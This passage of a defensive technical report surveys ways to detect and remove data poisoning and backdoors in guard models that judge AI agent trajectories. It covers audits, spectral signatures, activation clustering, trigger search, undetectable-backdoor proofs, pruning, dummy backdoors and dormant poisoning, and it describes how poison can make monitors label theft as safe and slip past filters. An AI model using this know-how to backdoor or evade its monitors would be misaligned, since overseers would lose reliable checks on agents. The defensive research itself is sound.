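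The easier measures give much of the protection against tampering. Creating a manifest takes a few commands, pinning takes one extra line in a training script, and the OpenSSF tool can sign a whole folder with one command. Recording the generator, prompts and checks takes more planning, but the pipeline already has this information while it runs, and reconstructing it a year later may be impossible. Tracking every human edit is probably the most tedious part, and a small team might reasonably do it only for changes to labels.

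Protecting contributors' identities is a harder problem. Sigstore's public log includes the signer's identity, which could deter people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee sharing examples of a product's failures. One of Croissant's examples attaches each annotator's age and gender to their labels, which could identify someone in a small group. For an audit, a code for each annotator would usually work as well.

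OpenSSF's format also accepts a key with no name attached. A pseudonymous contributor who always signs with the same key can build a reputation, and a team can find all of that person's contributions if one proves to be bad. But a dishonest contributor can create a new key and start again. Limiting each new key to 20 trajectories wouldn't stop an attacker who needed 50, because they could use three keys. Extra review for contributors without a history seems more sensible than excluding them, though it gives the team more work.

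Hosts such as Hugging Face could calculate and display a manifest for every dataset and make their download software pin a version by default, without asking publishers to do anything. Judging by Maven Central's figures, a signing requirement would probably work too, but it might drive away some of the volunteers who now share data.

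## Auditing a dataset before training

Someone has to examine the examples to find poison that was already in a dataset when its publisher signed it. A data audit is a search for such poison before anyone trains a working model on the dataset. The auditor may train a temporary model on the suspect data, study how it handles each example, and then discard the model.

### Reading and counting

Near-duplicates are the easiest thing to look for. An attacker who needs 50 poisoned trajectories might save effort by making small changes to a few originals. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity:

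$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of short word sequences in two trajectories. If they share 900 sequences and another 100 appear in only one of them, the similarity is 0.9. Synthetic corpora contain many innocent near-duplicates, because a pipeline like AgentDoG's can generate a safe and an unsafe version of the same run. Those pairs help the guard learn which detail changes the label. Thirty near-copies with the same label are more suspicious, and deleting all but one loses little useful data. But a language model can easily reword a trajectory, so this check mainly catches careless attackers.

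The auditor can also ask independent reviewers to label the trajectories again. Reviewers often disagree, so a cluster of rejected labels is stronger evidence of a fault than a single one. Suppose reviewers reject 10% of all labels in a corpus, but reject 18 of the 60 labels on trajectories that change bank details. At the 10% rate, they would reject about six of the 60, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so chance is unlikely to explain 18. The cause may be an unclear rule about who can approve such changes rather than poisoning, but the team should fix the labels either way. Reviewing only a random sample of a large corpus can miss poisoned trajectories. If 50 of 100,000 trajectories are poisoned, a sample of 500 will contain none of them 78% of the time.

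Correct labels pass that check, so the auditor also needs to look for features that occur almost only with one label. Some rare features will do so by chance, like the tools with five appearances in the earlier example. If half the corpus is safe and the auditor counts $F$ features that each appear in $n$ trajectories and have nothing to do with safety, the number that will appear only in safe ones by luck is about

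$$F \times 2^{-n}$$

If 100,000 features each appear ten times, about 98 would look like triggers by chance. If each appears 20 times, the expected number falls to about 0.1. A trigger in ten poisoned trajectories could therefore hide among chance patterns, while a trigger in 50 trajectories would stand out if the auditor had counted the right feature. A combination of two features would be much harder to find, because 100,000 features make about five billion pairs.

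Many features appear mostly under one label for good reasons. A command that erases a disk, for example, will appear mostly in unsafe runs. A person therefore has to judge whether each feature should affect the verdict. If it shouldn't, the team can add trajectories that contain the feature but have the missing label. For the forty safe payment runs described earlier, the team would add thefts carried out through the same accounting program. This would weaken the false link, whatever its cause.

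Finally, the auditor can compare contributors or generators. Suppose several generators each write 200 payment runs from the same prompts, and 70% of one generator's runs are safe, compared with half of all runs. Chance would usually shift one generator's share by only three or four percentage points. This comparison might reveal a preference like the one in the Phantom Transfer data, which survived data-level defences because it was spread thinly. The auditor needs a record of who or what wrote each example, and the method produces false alarms. Comparing SingGuard's 74 generators on each of its 185 risks would mean 13,690 comparisons, so even a one-in-a-thousand threshold would flag about 14 by chance.

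### Spectral signatures

A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, before classifying it. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found that poisoned examples often have unusual representations even when the inputs look ordinary. They attribute this to training, which amplifies the trigger because it strongly predicts the attacker's label.

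The auditor trains a temporary model on the suspect data and then takes all the examples with one label. After subtracting their average representation $\bar{R}$, the auditor finds the direction $v$ along which the representations vary most. Each example $x_i$, with representation $R(x_i)$, gets the outlier score

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The auditor removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest. To decide how many to remove, the auditor guesses the largest number of poisoned examples the dataset could contain and multiplies it by 1.5. The method therefore loses some clean data even when it removes every poisoned example.

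Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images that carried a small mark. In one test, the network classified 98.6% of marked test images from another class as cats. The method removed all 250 poisoned images, and retraining reduced the rate to 8.3%, compared with 8.0% for a network trained on clean data. In another test, the method missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but the retrained network misclassified only 2% of marked images. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images.

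The method is sure to work if the poisoned and clean examples are far enough apart. A sufficient condition is

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where the two $\mu$s are the groups' average representations, $\sigma$ is an upper limit on the spread within each group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of poison among examples with that label. Tran and colleagues call the constant 6 somewhat arbitrary, but the dependence on $\varepsilon$ matters for trajectory corpora. Suppose 50 poisoned trajectories carry the label safe, as does half the corpus. In a corpus of 1,000 they make up 10% of the safe label, and the condition requires a distance of about $8\sigma$. In a corpus of 100,000 they make up 0.1%, and it requires about $77\sigma$. The method may still work at shorter distances, but the guarantee is hardest to meet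 in large corpora, where the same 50 examples might plant a backdoor just as well.

Subtle poison can also blend in with clean data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral signatures detection method on poisoned images that had no visible trigger and whose representations closely resembled those of clean images. The researchers applied the method to the category they knew was poisoned and flagged 135 images to find 100 poisoned ones. It still found none in most tests and almost half in the best one.

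Researchers still use spectral signatures as a reference point. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the method as one of two examples of detecting poisoned data before training. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines it for models that read code, where attacks succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

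### Activation clustering

A network can give two examples the same label for different reasons. If someone adds a trigger to a record of an agent committing theft and labels it safe, a monitor trained on it may respond internally to both the theft and the trigger. An ordinary safe run contains neither. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used this kind of difference to search for poisoned examples.

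They trained a network on the suspect data and recorded the activations (output numbers) of its last hidden layer for every example. They then reduced each example's activations to ten numbers and divided the examples with each label into two groups, $C_1$ and $C_2$. The division aims to minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{2} \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert a_i - m_j \rVert^2$$

where $a_i$ is the reduced list for example $i$ and $m_j$ is the average of group $C_j$. Each example therefore ends up in the group whose average is closer.

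Activation clustering splits the examples under each label into two groups, even in clean data, so the auditor has to decide whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues found it most reliable to retrain the network without the suspicious group, then use the new network to classify that group. The score is $\ell/p$, where $\ell$ is the number of examples in the group that the new network gives their recorded label, and $p$ is the number it gives the most common other label. A score below 1 suggests poison. For example, if a retrained guard classifies 55 of 60 trajectories labeled safe as unsafe, the score is 5/55, or about 0.09. In ten comparisons by Chen and colleagues, poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean groups at least 3.5.

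The method separated poisoned from clean data almost perfectly on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews. In the film review test, which is the closest of the three to a monitor's task, the researchers added an odd signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative, so that these made up 10% of the negative class. The method found every poisoned review with no false positives.

In all these tests, however, the poison came from another class and carried the wrong label. The forty safe payment runs would probably pass, because their labels are correct and a guard retrained without them could still recognise each one as safe.

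Quicker checks on the groups, such as the silhouette score (a measure of how clearly they separate), can also raise false alarms. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that scores for clean and backdoored image sets overlapped, and that many clean sets scored near the top. In a trajectory corpus, two clear groups might just be browser runs and command-line runs. Poisoned examples also may not separate well from clean ones, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports for single-pixel triggers.

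### Influence on a trusted set

*AgentDoG 1.5* selects its training examples using an influence score based on gradients. An example's gradient has one number for each model parameter, showing how the training loss would change if that parameter changed. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient, so examples with similar gradients change the model in similar ways.

The team first prepares a small target set $Q$ of risky cases. Each case $q$ has a right answer $y_q^+$, which identifies the risk, and a wrong answer $y_q^-$, which misses it or plays it down. The gradients of these answers give a direction that favours correct risk verdicts:

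$$g_{\text{guard}} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \pi_q \left( g_{(q,\,y_q^+)} - g_{(q,\,y_q^-)} \right)$$

The weight $\pi_q$ is the model's current preference for the right answer, from 0 to 1. The score of a candidate example $z$ is the dot product of its own gradient with this direction:

$$s(z) = g_z \cdot g_{\text{guard}}$$

For example, in a model with only two parameters and a direction of (2, 1), a correctly labelled theft with gradient (1, 1) scores 3. The same theft labelled safe has gradient (−1, −1) and scores −3. An unrelated example with gradient (1, −2) scores 0. The team keeps the examples with the highest scores.

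This could catch a theft labelled safe if the target set includes a similar theft. It might also catch a backdoor example even if no one knows the trigger, because until the model learns to treat the trigger as an exception, the example trains it to label theft as safe, as any other mislabelled theft would.

Used as an audit, the score can miss some poisoned examples. Each of the forty safe payment runs teaches a correct verdict, so the score gives no reason to reject it. The target cases all concern missed risks, so an example that teaches the guard to flag harmless work could score well. The weight $\pi_q$ also gives less weight to harms that the model already misses. A case might have a weight of 0.1 if the model strongly prefers the wrong answer, compared with 0.9 if the model handles it well. These choices make sense because the team wanted to select useful training data and avoid overfitting,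 not to find poison.

The target set needs protection too. If someone swapped the right and wrong answers in the cases about bank details, poisoned examples about that harm would score well and the examples that could correct them would be rejected. In a set of 100 cases, ten swaps would affect a tenth of the cases that set the direction. The set should stay out of any repository that outsiders can edit, and it should have a signed manifest to reveal changes. It is also small enough for people to read every case, which is rarely true of the corpus.

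### Tests on language-model data

Data filters have mostly done badly in recent tests. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics questions and answers. The attack was meant to make the trained model leak other contributors' questions, so the poison consisted of reasonable-looking exchanges with no wrong labels. The researchers tested three anomaly detectors on the questions, the answers and both together, and asked a language model to judge each example. Five of these ten set-ups found no poison. The best, a detector called CVDD applied to the answers, flagged about 100 examples, of which about 38 were poisoned. The language model flagged more than 200, of which four were poisoned, no better than choosing at random.

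*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) poisoned 1% of 10,000 examples to bias what a model refused to answer, then tested a filter that removes the examples hardest for the model to learn. The filter relies on the theory that models learn clean data faster than poison. Deleting the hardest half removed only 48% of the poison, so the remaining data was about as heavily poisoned as before. Refusals were easier for the model to learn than ordinary answers. A one-word safety verdict may be easy to learn too, which would make this filter a poor choice for guard-model training data.

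*TraceGuard* (2026) reports much better results for a filter designed for images paired with text. The filter caught at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 poisoned datasets, though it wrongly flagged up to 16.2% of the clean examples. The average share of poison caught by three older filters ranged from 7.4% to 46.9%.

| Filter | Test data | Poison caught | Clean examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
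| CVDD, on answers | Mathematics questions and answers | 38.8% | About 1.3% |
| Language model as judge | Mathematics questions and answers | 4.1% | About 5% |
| Removing the hardest half | Examples that bias refusals | 48% | About 50% |
| TraceGuard | 19 image-and-text datasets | At least 90% | Up to 16.2% |
| VDC, the best older filter | 19 image-and-text datasets | 46.9% on average | 23.0% on average |

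A filter can miss some poisoned examples and still prevent a backdoor, because a backdoor needs a minimum number of them. Suppose 50 of 20,000 trajectories are poisoned. A filter that catches 90% would leave five, probably too few to plant even a simple fault. One that catches 38.8% would leave about 31, which might be enough. If the better filter also flagged 10% of clean trajectories, the team would lose about 2,000 of them. That may be acceptable, unless most come from one kind of run and removing them creates a new imbalance. People could review the flagged trajectories instead of deleting them, but only about one in 45 would be poisoned.

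None of these tests used agent trajectories, and a determined attacker could adapt to whichever filter a team chose. In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) explained that filters usually rely on poison differing sharply from other examples with the same label. An attacker can make the poison less distinct, though this also weakens its effect on the model. They noted that few researchers had tested defences against attackers who knew how those defences worked.

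### Partition and vote

A team can also limit the effect of poisoned examples without finding them. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote. A poisoned example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. They assign each example to a part by hashing its content, so adding one example doesn't move any others. Training must also be repeatable, with a fixed order and fixed random seeds, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

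If the winning verdict gets $n_1$ votes and the other gets $n_2$, the verdict is certain to survive

$$\bar{\rho} = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or removed examples, where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the other verdict and 0 if it wouldn't. The brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 50 guards judge a run in which the agent changed a supplier's bank details, and 40 vote unsafe while 10 vote safe. With $t = 1$, the result is 14. Even if each of 14 added examples changed a vote, unsafe would still win by 26 to 24. A fifteenth could produce a tie, which a cautious team would count as unsafe.

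Editing an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one that may go into a different part. The guarantee here therefore covers only seven edited trajectories. Levine and Feizi also describe a version for attacks that change only labels. It ignores the label when assigning an example to a part, so each changed label affects only one vote.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided the trigger alone wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

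The drawback is that each model sees very little data. If the whole corpus has 1,000 trajectories, each of the 50 guards learns from 20, which may not include every kind of harm. Levine and Feizi tested parts of that size by dividing 60,000 images of handwritten digits among 3,000 models. A typical model classified only 49.5% of test images correctly, although the vote of all 3,000 reached 93.4%. Fifty weak guards would have far fewer votes to average out their mistakes.

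On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, 50 models trained on 1,000 images each were right 56.4% of the time individually and 70.2% of the time when they voted. For at least half of the test images, the vote was correct and guaranteed to stay correct if up to nine training examples were added or removed. Using 250 models lowered the vote's accuracy to 55.7% and the guarantee to five examples, because the weaker models seldom agreed by a wide margin.

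Guards might do better with 20 examples because they start from a pretrained language model. In the version for label attacks, the CIFAR-10 models shared features learned from all the images without their labels. With only 50 labelled images each, they were right 75.8% of the time individually and 89.0% of the time when they voted. But a fault in a shared starting model could affect every vote, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

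A cleverer voting scheme may not do much better than partition and vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this defence is nearly optimal if the paper's conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible.

The number of guards also limits the protection, since changing about half of them can overturn even a unanimous vote. Withstanding 50 added examples would take about 100 guards. A corpus of 1,000 trajectories would give each guard ten, while a corpus of 100,000 would give each 1,000, about as many as AgentDoG 1.5 used. The larger corpus makes the method plausible, but every verdict would require running 100 guards instead of one.

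Someone who contributes hundreds of poisoned examples could still affect most of the parts. A team could assign each contributor's whole output to a single part, so that one contributor could change only one vote. But an attacker could open more accounts, and this arrangement offers no protection if a single faulty generator wrote the entire corpus.

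## Testing and repairing a trained guard model

A team that downloads a trained guard model often can't audit the training data, because the developer may not have published it. A team that filters its own training data may still miss some of the poison. Either team can test the guard itself and try to repair it without identifying the trigger.

### What a better test set needs

Developers usually test a model on examples from the same source as its training data, so the test can share the training data's mistakes. This is a risk for AgentDoG and ATBench.

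Measuring accuracy on held-out data seldom exposes a backdoor. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on partly poisoned collections of images. In one collection, only about 2% of the images carried the trigger. With some combinations of network and trigger, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time, yet the classifiers scored about as well on held-out images from the poisoned collection as on clean ones.

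A better test would come from people who had no part in making the training data. They would also use a different generator, so that the two datasets are less likely to omit the same risks or repeat the same phrasing. The test should stay secret, because developers sometimes train on public benchmarks, and an attacker could use a public test to check that a poisoned guard passes it.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) shows that an outside benchmark, or training data offered to raise scores on it, can carry poison. One common filter looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, but the poisoned text scored as more probable than the clean text. With false alarms limited to 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in two others. A team can still test on an outside benchmark, but it should be wary of training on data that comes with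 it.

The test should also include matched pairs, which are two trajectories that differ in one harmless feature. Suppose a tester takes 200 unsafe trajectories and copies each one, changing only the name of the accounting program. The right verdict is unsafe every time. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which the guard catches the original but misses the copy, and $c$ the number in which it does the reverse. The new name then changes the miss rate by about

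$$\Delta = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs. With $b = 24$ and $c = 4$, the guard misses 10 percentage points more harm when the agent uses the second program. If the name made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in that direction would happen about once in 11,000 tests. Comparing two unrelated sets of runs would be less convincing, since one set might simply be harder.

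This test could expose a guard that had learned the pattern in the forty safe payment runs, whatever caused it. The tester has to change the name in every tool call and output, or the guard may react to the mismatch instead. The pairs also test only the features that someone thought to vary. Trying all 5,973 tools in AgentDoG 1.5's pool on 50 trajectories would take about 300,000 verdicts, which is feasible for a small guard, but there are too many possible phrases to try them all.

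### Searching for an unknown trigger

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how well this kind of search works. They built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each combination of settings, they also trained a clean model on the same data without the poison. The triggers included single words, fixed phrases, groups of related names, a style of writing and any mention of a particular person. The planted faults ranged from answering harmful requests to writing negatively about that person. The simulated defender had the model's weights and knew which fault to look for, but had no training data or clean copy of the model.

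Some of the models were similar to a guard model in that they classified text as safe or unsafe, although they classified only single messages. The table shows the strongest backdoor the team planted in each model.

| Classifier built on | Harmful messages called safe, no trigger | Harmful messages called safe, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1% | 100% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 14% | 100% |
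| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8% | 96% |

The simplest search worked best. The team inserted each of about 24,000 random words and word fragments, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts, for a total of about 3.6 million tests per model. They then ranked the insertions by how often each one produced the fault. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three more sophisticated methods, which used the model's gradients to adjust the inserted text step by step, found other text that broke the model's safety rules but never found the trigger.

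The search was easier because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A defender could cover single-word triggers by listing every word in the model's vocabulary. But a vocabulary of 100,000 words makes 10 billion two-word phrases, and a list of words can't cover a trigger that is a style of writing.

Hughes and colleagues report ranks rather than conventional hit and false-alarm rates. In the OLMo-3-7B classifier, 22 other candidates ranked above the trigger. Even a high rank can mean little. The trigger ranked first in the Qwen3-4B classifier, but 97% of the random candidates also flipped the verdict. That classifier called only 1% of harmful messages safe with nothing inserted, so it may have learned to treat almost any stray word as the trigger. A tester would struggle to find the real trigger in such a guard but would easily notice that something was wrong.

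To separate real triggers from other text that breaks the rules, the team looked inside the models. They calculated a number, $\sigma_1$, for how strongly the input affects the link between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusing. For each candidate $c$, they compared this number with its value when nothing was inserted:

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

A real trigger makes the model bypass its refusal mechanism, so the ratio falls. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.8 or less removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers. The measure is defined for refusals and for the tone of the model's writing, so a guard's verdicts would need a separate version.

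A tester may not need to guess the trigger exactly. One model that learned to react to names for a single American politician also reacted to other politicians, in up to 97% of tests. But most of the training sets were 10% poisoned, and a backdoor created with a much smaller share of poisoned data might be harder to set off by accident.

### Other ways to audit a model

A backdoor may leave a recognisable mark in the weight changes made by fine-tuning. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that compares a suspect model's weight changes with those of clean models. It flagged every backdoored model in the study. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, because they had been trained at a lower learning rate than the clean models used to set the threshold. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms. For Qwen models,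 the threshold was set using a single clean model, so the true false-alarm rate is uncertain. To test a guard this way, its user would also need clean guards for comparison, which few people have.

Some detectors work while the model is running. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that backdoored models write the attacker's chosen sentence with unusually steady confidence. Its detector flags an output when the model gives more than ten consecutive tokens a probability above 99%. This caught nearly all triggered outputs in most tests, but a guard's one-word answer is too short to set off the detector. The method might work on a guard that explains its verdicts, if the poisoned data had taught the guard a fixed explanation.

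*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) examines ways to audit text classifiers without access to their weights. One test case is a toxic-comment classifier with a trigger that makes it label a comment "toxic". This resembles a guard that raises false alarms on work an attacker selects more than one that misses harm.

An attacker who controls training can also try to hide evidence of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to stay close to the original model on ordinary inputs. Backdoors that changed the tone of a model's writing often survived this training, but those meant to stop the model from refusing mostly failed to form.

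### What testing cannot rule out

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker with enough control over training can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), using the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company wants to sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by slightly changing their applications, and the bank needs to know whether the classifier contains such a backdoor.

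Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde{h}$ a backdoored one. A test $A$ examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a reasonable time,

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1] - \Pr[A(\tilde{h})=1]\big| \le \text{negl}$$

where $\text{negl}$ is a difference too small to be useful.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in any classifier by adding a hidden check for a valid digital signature, the same tool publishers use to protect a manifest. An input with a valid signature gets whatever answer the attacker wants. Only someone with the private key can produce such an input, so a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers won't find the backdoor. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the check.

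Another backdoor construction stays hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and all the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but secretly chooses the starting numbers, which are supposed to be random. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for simple networks with one hidden layer, and call the construction a proof of concept. The bank could block the attack by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring proof that the company used them.

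These results apply most directly to a guard that someone else trained. A person who contributes 50 trajectories to a public corpus can't add a signature check to the guard's weights or choose its starting numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning probably wouldn't meet their strict definition of undetectable, because spectral signatures can expose it. They don't prove this, and some poisoned images have evaded spectral signatures.

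Kaneko proved that when an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with the model's weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn any rule the model can learn. In his tests with a simple secret rule, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85–93%.

The defender still has to get the examples, perhaps from an attack that someone has already discovered. Kaneko also tried starting from the backdoored model alone, using a program that searches for text likely to activate the backdoor. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger consisted of one or two particular strings, but it mostly failed when the trigger required ten. The theorem also leaves open the case of clean-label poisoning, where the attacker influences the model through the choice of inputs.

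### Further training and pruning

Researchers have tested further training and model merging on models that judge other models. The results for the newer repair methods come from models that write text or act as agents. None of the experiments below repaired a guard that reads whole trajectories.

Further training on trusted data is the most obvious repair, and it can work even though trusted examples rarely contain the trigger. Truong and colleagues found that a few passes over clean images removed most backdoors from their classifiers, though one type of network still failed on almost 20% of images with a certain trigger. Tong and colleagues cut the attack success rate on a poisoned judge from 93.8% to 6.25%, but the judge's agreement with a reference model on ordinary answers also fell, from 45% to 35%.

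An attacker who supplies the finished model can prevent this repair. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any neural network, with a modest increase in size, so that standard further training does not change it.

Pruning removes parts of the network that seem responsible for the backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) search for inserted words that make a harmful request look harmless inside the model, then remove the neurons most involved. On six open text-generating models, this cut the attack success rate by more than 95%, so an attack that had worked 80% of the time would work less than 4% of the time. Pruning affected only 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their normal performance.

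Cruder pruning does much worse. When Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, the success rate of attacks on refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter. For backdoors that changed a model's tone, removing 90% of the network raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

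### Planting a dummy backdoor

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) describes a way to remove an unknown backdoor by adding a known one. The defender trains the model to misbehave when its input contains a chosen trigger, then trains it to behave properly on the same trigger. The second step often removes the unknown backdoor as well.

They think this works because backdoors with the same aim use similar internal mechanisms. To check, they measured how a trigger $t$ changes the model's activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, averaged over a set of prompts $D$:

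$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_\ell(g(x,t)) - h_\ell(x)\big]$$

Here $g(x,t)$ is the prompt $x$ with the trigger added. For triggers of the same type, the changes in the middle and later layers pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1, where 1 means identical directions. For triggers of different types, the similarity was often 0.6 to 0.8.

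The table compares repairs on Llama-3.1-8B, which the team had poisoned to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. It shows how often the attack still worked after each repair, for three kinds of unknown trigger.

| Repair | Random string | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Compressing the weights to 4 bits | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% |
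| Pruning half of the fine-tuned add-on | 74.8% | 91.9% | 70.7% |
| Further training on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

The repair used only 200 examples to plant the dummy backdoor and 200 to remove it, along with some ordinary refusals. Llama's helpfulness score didn't fall, but a Mistral model's score dropped from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it and might design a backdoor that works differently inside the model.

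The defender also has to know what the attacker wants. A dummy backdoor that made the model insulting did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. For a guard, the defender can easily guess that the attacker most likely wants unsafe runs to be called safe. A backdoor that causes false alarms does the opposite, so it would probably need a separate dummy.

### Merging two models

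Merging averages the weights of two models that developers fine-tuned from the same base:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a change that poisoning made in only one of the models is half as large in the merged model and may be too weak to alter the verdict. Against Tong and colleagues' strongest attack, merging reduced the success rate from 93.8% to zero and raised the judge's agreement with the reference model from 45% to 53.8%. Against their weakest attack, which had hardly worked, merging lowered agreement from 55% to 35%. These results are for a judge that scores answers from 1 to 5, not for the toxicity guard that the same team poisoned.

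Merging takes little computing but requires a suitable second model. If two guards learned the same fault from the same corpus, averaging them could preserve it in full. Tong and colleagues merged two poisoned judges, and the repair still worked. One judge had learned to score single answers and the other to choose between two, so the poison may have changed their weights differently.

### When further training activates the fault

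Further training can also make a model worse. In dormant poisoning, an attacker releases a model that behaves well until someone trains it on harmless data. Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, planted such faults in four agents, two of which also read screenshots. The agents took harmful actions in 8–23% of test cases before further training, and in 65–94% after ordinary training on harmless tasks.

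The attacker has to control the released model, because planting the fault involves simulating the user's later training. Someone who only contributes trajectories to a corpus couldn't do that. The attack matters for guards because guard developers usually start from a model that someone else released.

The defence starts with 50 harmful requests. For each one, the team records the released model's own response and has the model write a harmless version of the request. A harmful request might ask the agent to install software from an untrusted link, for example, while the harmless version asks it to open the official download page. Before each training step, the program previews the step's effect and adds a penalty if the step would weaken the safe behaviour:

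$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\max(0,\delta_i) + \max(0,\tilde{\delta}_i)\big]$$

The term $\delta_i$ is positive if the step would make the recorded response to harmful request $i$ less likely. The term $\tilde{\delta}_i$ is positive if the step would make the same response to the harmless version more likely, which discourages the model from refusing everything. The constant $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $n$ is the number of requests.

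With this defence, the rate of harmful actions fell to between 0% and 14.2%, and the agents lost at most about one point of task performance. The method also worked on three language models with an ordinary trigger-based backdoor. After further training, they answered at most 6% of harmful requests, compared with 64–75% without the defence.

Lee and colleagues tested chat models and agents, not classifiers or judges. A guard's developer could try the same method with unsafe trajectories and their harmless twins, but someone would have to check the guard's original verdicts first. If the guard already classified a theft as safe, the penalty would help preserve that mistake.
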